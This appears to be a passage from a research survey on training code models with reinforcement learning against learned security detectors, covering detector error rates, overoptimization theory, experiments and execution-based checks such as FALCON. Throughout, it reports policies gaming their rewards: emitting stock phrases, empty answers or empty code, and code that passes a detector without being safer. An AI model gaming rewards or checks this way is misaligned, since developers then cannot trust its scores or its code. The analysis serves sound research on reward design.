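These results don't necessarily contradict the success of frontier models at finding vulnerabilities in large software projects, because a judge that reads one program once works under very different conditions. Thang and colleagues mention two examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Codex Security, which search existing codebases for vulnerabilities, validate them and help repair them.

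One difference is that mistakes matter less in a vulnerability search, which succeeds if it finds some real flaws and can discard false leads. A reward requires a verdict on every rollout. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a judge has GPT-5.2's error rates on CWEval source code. The judge would flag about 7 of the vulnerable functions and 499 of the secure ones. An agent that can test all 506 by running the code may confirm most of the 7 real vulnerabilities and discard the rest. Used as a reward without that testing, the same judge would penalize about half of the secure programs.

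An agent can also read the rest of the repository, including a function's callers. Training rollouts often have no surrounding project, so an agent judging them loses part of this advantage.

Tools and execution let an agent try an attack and see what happens, and it can try many times. Le and colleagues measured the effect of more attempts by asking models to write attack scripts against GPT-5.4's solutions to CWEval. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one script produced a flagged trace, in percent:

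| Scripts requested per task | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| 2–5 | 14 | 26 | 27 |
| 5–10 | 17 | 34 | 36 |
| 10–20 | 17 | 39 | 40 |

More attempts doubled GPT-5.4's success but barely helped the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the increase may be false alarms, because the verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of secure cases on CWEval's own inputs. If such errors were independent, 15 scripts would produce at least one false alarm for about a third of secure programs. Errors on the same program are probably related, so the real share should be lower, but the risk still grows with every attempt.

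Agents that make many attempts therefore need to confirm each finding. On a set of repository tasks, Le and colleagues' automatic checks rejected 11% of 24,515 attack scripts, for example because a script never ran the code it claimed to attack or produced the harmful effect itself. Rajan found a similar problem when a model had to write incorrect patches that passed a project's tests. When the model hadn't seen the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that fix, which Rajan could detect only by comparing the two.

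### What a more thorough check would cost

A one-pass GPT-5.2 verdict on source code costs about 1 cent. Le and colleagues trained each policy on 262,000 rollouts (655 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt, 50 passes over the prompts), so judging each rollout once would cost about $2,700. For SecCoderX's 1.2 million rollouts (24,000 prompts, ten rollouts per prompt, five passes), it would cost about $12,000.

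Rajan's audit used a modest check that runs the code. For each of 876 patches from a training set, a model wrote a script that compared the patch's behavior with that of the correct fix. The model calls cost $45.88 in total, or about 5 cents per patch, not counting the computing time to run the scripts. At that rate, checking the two training runs would cost about $14,000 and $63,000. The check also needs a correct fix for comparison, which a new rollout doesn't have.

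A full search by an agent would cost more because it involves many model calls and repeated execution. Each dollar spent per rollout would add $262,000 to the cost of the smaller training run and $1.2 million to that of the larger one. The search would also be slow. The coding agents in Le and colleagues' repository tests had limits of 30 to 60 minutes per task. If checking a rollout took 30 minutes, the 512 rollouts in one of their training steps would need 256 machine-hours. For their own reward, they had a small model write the attack scripts once per task and reused the scripts throughout training.

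## How do a detector's errors change what a policy learns?

Thorough checks are too slow to run on every rollout, so most security rewards rely on quick verdicts that are often wrong. The harm from these errors depends largely on whether the policy can learn to exploit them.

### From error rates to advantages

Suppose a cleared program earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0. The detector clears a secure program unless it raises a false alarm, and it clears a vulnerable program only when it misses the vulnerability. Therefore

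average reward of secure programs = 1 − false-alarm rate

average reward of vulnerable programs = 1 − detection rate

difference = detection rate − false-alarm rate = net score

GRPO then divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is √(c(1 − c)) if the detector clears a share c of the rollouts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of secure programs exceeds that of vulnerable ones by

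advantage gap = net score / √(c(1 − c))

If half the rollouts for a prompt are secure, a detector with a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 68% clears 32% of the secure programs and 11% of the vulnerable ones, or 21.5% overall. The difference between the two clearance rates is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the normalized gap is 0.21 / 0.41 = 0.51.

The table compares this detector with a much better one and a much worse one. The last two columns cover groups of eight rollouts, four secure and four vulnerable. They show how often the detector clears more secure rollouts than vulnerable ones, and how often it clears more vulnerable ones. In the remaining groups, it clears equal numbers of both.

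| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net score | Advantage gap | Clears more secure programs | Clears more vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 1.80 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.51 | 62% | 11% |
| 81% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 33% | 30% |

The two weaker detectors have roughly the error rates of SecCoderX's detector on ProSec and PrimeVul.

The formula is approximate because it treats the mean and standard deviation as fixed. In a group of eight, both depend on the eight verdicts, which are sometimes all the same. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives gaps of 1.67, 0.44 and 0.02, which are 7% to 16% smaller than the formula's.

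A net score of 0.01 still carries a little information, but it takes about 800 groups for the expected lead of the secure programs to match the random variation in their average lead.

### Errors that mostly slow training

If the error rates stay fixed and depend only on whether a program is secure, the net score determines the direction of training. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for p, the share of rollouts that are bad (here, vulnerable):

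rate of change of p = −η × advantage gap × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If the net score is positive, p falls toward zero. If it is zero, p drifts, and if it is negative, p rises toward 100%. As long as the net score stays positive, noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not its final result. At p = 50%, a detector with a net score of 0.21 trains the policy about a quarter as fast as a perfect detector would, and one with a net score of 0.01 about one-eightieth as fast. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when the net score was positive and fell when it was negative.

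Training also tolerated a lot of random noise in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. The average test score stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free result when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the margins of error allow larger losses.

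Reversing the rewards for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to fewer than half the groups, the average update still points in the right direction. Errors in individual rollouts did more harm because they scramble the ranking within a group. With 10% noise, the best score was 86% when errors affected individual rollouts and 89% when they affected whole groups, compared with 90% without noise. The 86% result is more relevant to detectors, which judge each rollout separately.

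Reversing 30% of verdicts gives a net score of 0.40, well above what most detectors reach on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Some models have learned from rewards with an even lower net score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, a net score of 0.20. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, almost as high as the 76% it reached with correct rewards. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

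An improvement after training doesn't prove that the rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data. SecCoderX's largest gains also came from Qwen models, so a training run with random verdicts would be a useful control.

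### Errors that a policy can exploit

Suppose the detector with a net score of 0.01 also responds to a habit that has nothing to do with security. It labels as secure 30% of programs with the habit and 10% of programs without it. The habit then raises the expected reward by 0.20, twenty times the 0.01 gained by writing secure code. If half the rollouts have the habit, their average advantage is 0.5 higher than that of the others. Writing longer code could be such a habit, because security fixes usually add code.

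The problem remains at a net score of 0.21. If the same habit adds 20 points to the chance of being cleared, a vulnerable program with the habit passes 31% of the time, and a secure one without it passes 32%. Security and the habit both raise the expected reward, but the habit may be easier to learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference between random and exploitable errors. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built errors into the program that checked the answers. Random error rates of 20% or 50% delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Final accuracy fell when the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report 86% with a correct checker, 64% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

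The two words had such different effects because models that learned to write "Certainly" usually still worked through the sum, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature, the average advantage that outputs with the feature would receive from a perfect checker.

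For example, suppose four of eight versions of the SQL lookup function are secure, so each secure version has a true advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1. Four versions begin with a long comment. If three of those four are secure, the comment's conditional advantage is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. If only one is secure, it is −0.5. In the arithmetic experiments, when a common feature was rewarded, accuracy usually leveled off too early if the feature's conditional advantage was positive and collapsed if it was negative. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training.

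The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. When it accepted only the close answers on one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start but the final result was worse, apparently because training pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Models have exploited errors that nobody planted, too. Gupta and Joshi describe three cases from mathematics and reasoning tasks:

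- A language-model judge tended to accept answers that began with a phrase typical of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".
- Training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers.
- A policy trained with GRPO raised its score from a process reward model, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the answers were rephrased.

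A consistent error is harmless if the policy can't exploit it. In one study, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8 points. These errors did not reduce accuracy on held-out tests, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

### Why a detector's accuracy falls during training

Researchers evaluate a detector on a fixed set of programs, but training the policy changes the programs the detector scores. The policy learns to write more of whatever the detector marks as safe, including the kinds of vulnerable code the detector misses.

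Suppose vulnerable programs come in two styles. The detector catches 95% of those in style A but only 20% of those in style B, and it wrongly flags 30% of secure programs. At first, 10% of vulnerable programs are in style B. The detector itself never changes:

| Share of vulnerable programs in style B | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 30% | 0.575 |
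| 50% | 57.5% | 30% | 0.275 |
| 90% | 27.5% | 30% | −0.025 |

A test before training would give this detector a respectable net score of 0.575. But vulnerable programs earn an average reward of 0.05 in style A and 0.80 in style B, while secure programs earn 0.70, so vulnerable code in style B earns the most from the start. At first, training mostly replaces style A programs, and security improves. Once those are rare, the policy increases its reward by replacing secure programs with style B programs, and security declines.

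Direct evidence of falling accuracy is limited. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checked answers without a reference solution and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. That test did not involve reinforcement learning, but they also report that a process reward model became less accurate as training went on.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code generation. They replaced unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's score on executed tests peaked at 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the judge's reward kept rising. The gap could have other causes, because they ran each experiment only once and measured the judge's reward on training problems but the test score on separate ones.

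### Theories of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the standard description of this pattern. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized policies against those. The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

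true score = d × (α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A penalty on the KL divergence acted much like stopping early and did not raise the true score at a given distance.

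Independent noise alone can't produce such a decline. If the reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gain in quality = gain in reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, each extra point of reward adds a quarter of a point of quality on average, so expected quality never falls as reward rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to the policy's outputs leaving the range of the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that range but not beyond it.

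*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve when models learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimization. This is a concern for security training because it has mostly used policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. However, Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimization at both policy sizes they compared.

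*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the true reward and the training reward is less than 90 degrees, following the training reward improves both at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward. For a code model, this could happen once every query uses placeholders and only cosmetic changes still raise the training reward.

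They found such a decline in 19.3% of their experiments, all in small artificial environments. They also proved that stopping training early enough avoids the decline if the angle between the two rewards has a known upper limit. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

A vulnerability detector breaks the main assumptions behind the more reassuring of these results:

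| Result | Assumption | Why a detector breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise changes only the speed of learning (Rad and colleagues) | Errors depend only on whether a program is secure | Verdicts also depend on text unrelated to the flaw |
| Training tolerates 20% to 30% noise (Plesner and colleagues) | Errors strike at random and change each time | A detector tends to repeat its error on similar code |
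| The true score rises and falls along a predictable curve (Gao and colleagues) | The reward model learns from the policy's own outputs, with correct labels | Most detectors learn from public projects, with many wrong labels |
| Stopping early prevents a decline (Karwowski and colleagues) | The disagreement between the rewards has a known limit | Nobody has established such a limit |

The paired tests by Cichoń and Dmitruk demonstrate the first of these violations. The models' verdicts depended mostly on text that the fix did not change, and a policy can edit that text as easily as it can fix the flaw.

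### False alarms versus missed vulnerabilities

Studies of noisy rewards usually call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive. For a security reward, a false positive in this sense is a missed vulnerability, and a false negative is a false alarm.

If both kinds of error are random, which does more harm depends on how many programs are vulnerable. A detector that catches every vulnerability but wrongly flags 70% of secure programs has a net score of 0.30, as does one that raises no false alarms but misses 70% of vulnerabilities. When 80% of rollouts are vulnerable, the advantage gap in groups of eight is 0.73 for the first detector and 0.61 for the second. When 20% are vulnerable, the two figures swap. Missed vulnerabilities are therefore worse early in training, when most programs are vulnerable, and false alarms are worse later.

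Experiments give some support to the first half of this prediction. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a net score of 0.30, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected programs and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted ones. It scored 20.8 with correct rewards, so most of its programs were wrong in all three conditions.

The difference is larger for errors that follow a pattern. If a detector wrongly flags one way of writing secure code, the policy can switch to another. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every English answer, even correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, although more slowly than usual.

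In code generation, a policy that learns to avoid false alarms may write over-defensive programs that check the same input several times or reject valid input, such as names that contain an apostrophe. If the detector flags nearly every program that opens a file, the policy may stop opening files even when the task requires it. Unit tests can catch some of this damage, and developers can at least see from a low reward that something is wrong. They get no such sign when the detector misses a vulnerability, because the reward rises and the program still works.

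GRPO weakens the protection that comes from a detector flagging most programs. If the detector flags seven of eight rollouts, the one it clears gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not that program is secure. When half the rollouts are vulnerable, about a quarter of the programs cleared by the detector with a net score of 0.21 are also vulnerable. For the detector with a net score of 0.01, almost half of the cleared programs are vulnerable.

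## What happens when code models are optimized against weak detectors?

In theory, a policy can gain reward without writing safer code. In October 2026, Le and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In their first experiment, a model revised its own programs in response to automated feedback. In the second, they used GRPO to train two small policies on automated verdicts. A learned model's approval rose in both experiments. However, held-out results did not improve in the first, and the smaller policy's held-out results eventually fell in the second.

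### Five rounds of revision

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote a solution to each of CWEval's 119 tasks and revised it in a loop of five rounds. The feedback came from one of four sources:

- a language-model judge that compared the source code with a security rubric
- CodeQL
- generated security tests, in which a model wrote attacks together with the output it expected from a safe program
- FALCON, Le and colleagues' own system, which runs attack scripts and checks what the program does

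None of the four had access to CWEval's tests. The reported change in the table is the change in the share of programs that the feedback source itself considered secure. Func-Sec@1 is in percent and changes are in points:

| Source of feedback | Reported change | Func-Sec@1, first → fifth round | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | +16.0 | 60.5 → 60.5 | 0 |
| Generated tests | +11.8 | 61.3 → 59.7 | −1.7 |
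| CodeQL | +5.0 | 61.3 → 68.1 | +6.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | 61.3 → 86.6 | +25.2 |

The judge's net change of zero combines a gain in Python with losses in C++ and Go. The number of programs that passed all tests rose from 16 to 22 of 25 in Python and fell from 14 to 10 of 21 in C++ and from 8 to 6 of 19 in Go. The samples are small, but the results fit Lin and colleagues' finding that a judge was far more accurate on Python than on C++.

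Real repairs could explain only part of the judge's 16-point gain. About 60% of the first drafts passed every test, so at most 40% were vulnerable by CWEval's standard. If the judge had GPT-5.2's error rates on source code, which give a net score of 22 points, repairing every vulnerable program would have raised the share it cleared by only about 9 points (0.22 × 40). The rest would have to come from revisions that passed the judge without removing a flaw, or from luck. Luck matters because the loop stops as soon as a program passes. If the judge sometimes gives similar code different verdicts, each extra round is another chance to be cleared.

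Func-Sec@1 also falls when a revision removes a flaw but breaks the program. The judge may therefore have made some programs safer while breaking them. False alarms make breakage more likely because they send secure, working programs back for unnecessary changes.

The generated tests did no better than the judge, even though they run the code. The model that writes a test also has to predict the correct output. If it predicts wrongly, a correct program fails the test and GPT-5.4-mini is told to change it.

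Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared many methods for improving generated code and estimated the margin of error for differences on CWEval at 5 to 9 points, depending on the model. By that estimate, FALCON's gain of 30 tasks is too large to be chance, CodeQL's gain of eight is borderline, and the judge's gain of zero is compatible with a small gain or loss.

### Training on a single security reward

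For the second experiment, Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO. Every run gave equal weight to the share of unit tests passed and to a security reward, and only the source of the security reward changed. One source was SecCodePRM, the step scorer by Yu and colleagues. Another was the static analyzer from REAL, an earlier training system. The third was FALCON, which gave 0 if its fixed rules recognized a violation caused by an attack script, and 1 otherwise.

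The policies trained on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+, a collection of security-sensitive coding tasks. The held-out score comes from 164 other tasks in the same collection, which has its own unit tests and safety tests. Le and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds. These are the final Func-Sec@1 scores, in percent:

| Security reward | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
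| REAL's static analyzer | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |

All the policies steadily increased their own training reward, but with SecCodePRM or REAL, the 3B policy's held-out score eventually declined while its reward was still rising. Le and colleagues call this pattern consistent with overoptimization. Plesner and colleagues saw the same pattern when a small judge replaced unit tests. The policies with FALCON in their reward also stayed closer to their starting point in KL divergence. This fits Gao and colleagues' account, in which the true score falls once a policy has moved too far from its starting point.

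The 3B result is the best evidence so far that a learned security reward can be overoptimized, but it has several weaknesses.

The paper gives no numbers for the untrained policies, and none of the runs used unit tests alone. The scores therefore rank the rewards but don't show whether SecCodePRM's verdicts were better than no security reward. They also don't show whether the 3B policy ended up worse than it began or only worse than its peak.

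Memorization could also contribute to the decline. Each policy trained on the same 655 tasks 50 times. The reward comes from those tasks and the held-out score from others, so a policy that memorized its training tasks would also show a rising reward and a falling score. But the policy trained with FALCON repeated the tasks just as often and finished 20 points above the one trained with SecCodePRM, so the choice of security reward must account for much of that gap.

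Le and colleagues designed the winning reward, and it has some advantages. A model wrote its attack scripts for these training tasks, and both FALCON and the held-out tests judge programs by running them. But the experiment reused REAL's code, tasks and unit-test reward, so it wasn't obviously biased against REAL. The experiment also provides a check that REAL lacked, because REAL's developers, as Kadam notes, evaluated it with the same analyzers that had supplied its reward.

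The ranking of the two weaker rewards is less certain. SecCodePRM trails REAL by 9 points at 3B but by less than 3 points, or about four tasks, at 7B.

The paper includes none of the programs these policies wrote, so it is unknown whether the 3B policy learned to write code that only looks safe or became worse at solving the tasks.

### Other policies trained on security verdicts

Quan and colleagues ran a comparable experiment as a baseline for SRCode. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with ordinary PPO and a learned reward for the whole program, without SRCode's token rewards. The results depend on how the benchmark decides what is secure (in percent):

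| Benchmark | Source of the verdict | Untrained | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 75.9 | 84.5 |
| CyberSecEval | Static rules | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| CWEval, C and C++ | Executed tests | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| CWEval, Python | Executed tests | 45.0 | 45.8 |

The drop on C and C++ amounts to a single task, so it isn't evidence of harm. But results on executed tests did not clearly improve, even though results measured by CodeQL improved by nearly nine points. When Quan and colleagues applied the same PPO training to a policy they had already fine-tuned on security data, all three scores in their ablation fell by about two points.

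They suggest that a reward for the whole program makes the policy more conservative, which raises its CodeLMSec score but doesn't necessarily make its code safer in real use. The one program they print from this policy exits on an invalid array index instead of returning −1, which fits that explanation.

The effect is more extreme when the reward doesn't check whether the code works. Kadam reports that a policy trained with REAL on code quality alone wrote empty code or comments. That reward came from program analysis, but an empty program also contains no vulnerable code for a learned detector to flag.

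Kadam also trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, on a reward that combined unit tests with static analysis. He compared them with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs and a ranker based on static analyzers picks one. The trained models did better only when measured by the analyzers' count of problems. On CWEval and on BaxBench, which attacks working web applications, the differences were within the margin of error.

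Best-of-n selection can over-optimize an imperfect score even without training. As the 31-billion-parameter model drew more than four samples per task, the ranker selected programs with fewer analyzer warnings, but Func-Sec@1 on CWEval fell.

### Independent re-evaluations of secure code models

Developers of secure code models often evaluate them with static analysis. Researchers who retest those models with tests that run the generated code usually find smaller gains, and sometimes losses.

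Kadam ran the broadest comparison, testing 66 techniques on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and using the original code where it was available. Of the 29 techniques that target security, 23 produced fewer CyberSecEval warnings than best-of-n sampling. Only six had a higher Func-Sec@1 on CWEval.

The other 23 did not necessarily make the model less secure. The baseline, best-of-n with about four calls per task, is harder to beat than a single answer, and the typical margin of error on CWEval was 6 points. The 29 techniques include prompting and revision methods as well as training. Still, lowering a rule-based count was clearly easier than writing code that both works and resists attack.

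Quan and colleagues retested two training methods, SafeCoder and the preference-based DiSCo, on three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In all six cases, the CodeLMSec score rose and Func-Sec@1 on CWEval's C and C++ tasks fell. Each drop is only one to five tasks, and Quan and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But Peng and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote, had also found that SafeCoder halved Func-Sec@1 for CodeLlama-7B.

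*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec on 180 Python tasks. SVEN, whose developers also built the dataset of the same name, steers a model with a learned prefix. PromSec repeatedly repairs a program and rewrites the prompt until a static analyzer finds no weakness or the attempts run out.

Researchers counted a program as secure and functional only if CodeQL, the Python analyzer Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge, and the unit tests all agreed. Compared with this standard, static analyzers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37% and 60% of the programs that passed as secure did not work.

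The factor of 7 to 21 is probably too high, because language-model judges reject many secure programs and a single rejection was enough to fail a program here. The share of broken programs should depend less on GPT-4o's judgments, and it is a serious problem by itself. An optimizer that only has to eliminate an analyzer's warnings can do so by removing the code that made the program useful.

Tessa and colleagues then changed the wording around each task. For example, they rewrote comments as a beginner's questions, or turned advice to validate input into advice to disable validation. The share of programs that were both secure and functional fell to between 3% and 17%. Some failures are to be expected when the prompt advises disabling validation, but a beginner's question doesn't ask for insecure code. A policy that has learned to respond to particular cues in a prompt could fail in the same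 way.

None of these audits covers a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a learned detector as the reward. They are relevant because the audited methods share such a policy's weakness of relying on an automated verdict on source code, either to guide the method or to measure its success.

### Why SecCoderX and SRCode still report gains

The gains that SecCoderX and SRCode reported on CWEval after using learned verdicts conflict with these results less than they seem to. SecCoderX changed the combined CWEval score by +3.9, +1.4 and −0.9 points for its three policies, all smaller than Kadam's margins of error for CWEval. SRCode's gain of 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is five tasks out of 52, and a test that small has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points if Kadam's figures carry over. Quan and colleagues also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness.

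If the gains are real, several differences between the experiments could explain them.

**Two programs generated for the same task differ more than a function and its fixed version do.** A detector that can't tell a function from its fixed version may therefore still recognize the safer of two generated programs. There is good support for this. SecCoderX's detector had a net score of 21 points on model-written programs, but only 1 on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Using SecCodePRM to rank 20 samples per task raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Func-Sec@1 by 10 points.

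But the same SecCodePRM produced the worst policies in Le and colleagues' experiment. Wider differences between programs can explain why training helps at first, but they don't prevent a policy from later learning to exploit the scorer.

**The reward favors code similar to the original policy's.** SecCoderX rewards programs that resemble the untrained policy's answer in length and syntax. Le and colleagues used only a weak KL-divergence penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. In SecCoderX's ablations, removing the length term eliminated the security gain on CWEval, which fits this explanation, but removing the syntax term increased the gain, which does not.

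In SRCode, Quan and colleagues limited change to the model in another way, by training only small adapter matrices (a method called LoRA) and leaving the original weights fixed. Ordinary PPO had the same restriction but showed no clear gain on executed tests. Anchoring may slow overoptimization, but no experiment has varied it while tracking results on held-out tests over a long run.

The published settings contradict the idea that SecCoderX's training was too short for a decline to appear. Wu and colleagues made five passes over up to 24,000 prompts in batches of 256, or about 470 training steps. Le and colleagues made 50 passes over 655 prompts in batches of 64, or about 510 steps. Both teams used the same learning rate and two updates per step.

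The main difference is how many times the policies saw each prompt, which was five for SecCoderX and 50 for Le and colleagues. Repeating a small set of tasks gives a policy more chances to memorize answers or perfect a trick that works on those tasks.

SRCode's training was much shorter. Quan and colleagues needed about 60 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation. Both papers report scores for finished policies, so neither would show an earlier peak.

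**The benchmarks miss the same vulnerabilities as the reward.** This explanation has the most evidence. SecCoderX's clearest gains are on CyberSecEval, which relies on static rules. Quan and colleagues used CodeQL to check the repaired programs in SRCode's fine-tuning data, and CodeQL also assigns the CodeLMSec scores, which rose by 12.8 points. The gap between static and executed results in the ordinary PPO run, the six retests and Kadam's comparison also supports this explanation.

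Shared blind spots can't explain all of SRCode's result, because its CWEval score rose too. Its teacher model has 480 billion parameters and may contain more security knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter detector or a 7-billion-parameter step scorer. SRCode's gain on CWEval is larger than any of SecCoderX's, so the experiment is worth repeating on more tasks.

### Experiments that are still missing

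No experiment described here trains a policy with GRPO on a general judge's yes-or-no verdict and tracks its held-out security over time. Le and colleagues' judge only guided revisions, and SRCode's teacher also marked individual tokens. Extending the repair-loop result to training is reasonable but untested. Training would give a policy many more chances to find a judge's mistakes than five revisions do, but it wouldn't show the policy the judge's explanations.

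Nobody has varied only the accuracy of a security detector. SecCodePRM, REAL and FALCON also differ in what they examine, how finely they score it and which weaknesses they cover. A cleaner test would be to train the same policy against several versions of one detector with different net scores, with one additional run on random verdicts and another on unit tests alone. Measuring each detector's errors on fresh rollouts during training would show whether the detector's accuracy falls before the security of the policy's code does.

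The policies trained on learned security verdicts have at most 7 billion parameters, so the effect on larger policies is also unknown. The decline was clearest at 3 billion, which might mean that larger policies resist overoptimization, but a more capable policy might also find a detector's weak points faster. GPT-5.4-mini's revisions satisfied a judge without improving the held-out score, so greater coding ability alone does not solve the problem.

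There is least evidence about the programs themselves. Kadam's review of 628 studies found documented cases in which reinforcement learning favored longer answers or exploited tests, but no study that measured how either affects code quality. Papers on policies trained on security verdicts print a few example programs, such as the one that exits on a bad index. A systematic comparison of the 3B policy's rollouts from before and after the decline could show what it had learned.

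## What makes a learned security reward safer to optimize?

In their training experiment, Le and colleagues got the highest held-out scores from rewards that combined a learned or static verdict with FALCON, their system that attacks a program and checks what it does. Running the program has the most direct evidence of any remedy in code security. Researchers have tested most of the other remedies, such as ensembles and limits on how far a policy may drift, on chat and summarization models.

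### How FALCON turns an attack into a verdict

FALCON separates finding an attack from judging its result. An attacker language model writes short scripts that call a function with hostile input but contain no expected output or verdict. FALCON runs the scripts in a sandbox and records an execution trace, including any database queries. A verifier then judges the trace without reading the source code.

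For the SQL lookup function, a script might pass in the name `CANARY' OR '1'='1`, where `CANARY` is a marker that is easy to find in the record:

| | Version that joins strings | Version with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Query sent to the database | `... WHERE name = 'CANARY' OR '1'='1'` | `... WHERE name = ?` |
| Separate parameter | None | `CANARY' OR '1'='1` |
| Rows returned | Every user | None |
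| SQL rule | Violation | No violation |
| Security reward in training | 0 | 1 |

The SQL rule reports a violation if the hostile text appears in the query itself and not in a separate parameter. Debugging messages, new variable names and reassuring comments don't change the query, so they don't change the verdict.

A badly written script can produce a fake violation. It might define its own unsafe `find_user` and attack that, or read a secret file and print the contents itself. FALCON applies nine checks to the text of each script and three to the record of its run. For example, it discards scripts that redefine their target function, and it counts evidence only if the record traces it to that function. In tests on whole repositories, the checks on the record accounted for about four fifths of rejected scripts.

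The verifier first looks for crashes caused by memory errors. This finds 68% of the insecure cases on CWEval, and adding 21 hand-written rules that cover 33 CWEs raises the figure to 97%. When FALCON guides repairs, a language model judges the cases that remain unclear. Le and colleagues left that judge out of training because a false alarm would repeatedly penalize the same correct code. In training, a program loses its security reward only if a crash or a rule confirms a violation. It keeps the full reward if the verdict is "uncertain" or if no script produced usable evidence.

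The fixed lookup function may depend on this leniency. FALCON's rules for declaring a database record safe require a return value of `None`, but the function returns an empty list, so FALCON's verdict may be "uncertain".

The small model that wrote the training scripts, Qwen3-8B, read the untrained policy's solutions first. Every later rollout then faced the same scripts.

### What executed checks miss

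A program that survives FALCON's scripts may still be open to other attacks. Suppose the policy writes a lookup function that joins strings but rejects any name containing `OR`. The function passes the script above, but an attacker can use a different condition. Reusing the scripts gives the policy many chances to learn such a filter. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest writing new scripts during training, but have not tried this.

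Coverage is a bigger problem in large projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to Python repositories, FALCON's feedback raised the share of tasks that met the security criteria by only 3 to 5 percentage points, such as from 20% to 25% for GPT-5.4. On CWEval's short programs, it raised Func-Sec@1 by 24 to 25 percentage points. For most insecure repository changes, therefore, either the scripts missed the flaw or the model didn't fix it.

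The hand-written rules also limit which weaknesses the reward can detect. SusVibes covers 77 CWEs, more than twice as many as the rules do. With the language-model judge switched off, a weakness without a rule can lower the reward only if it crashes the program.

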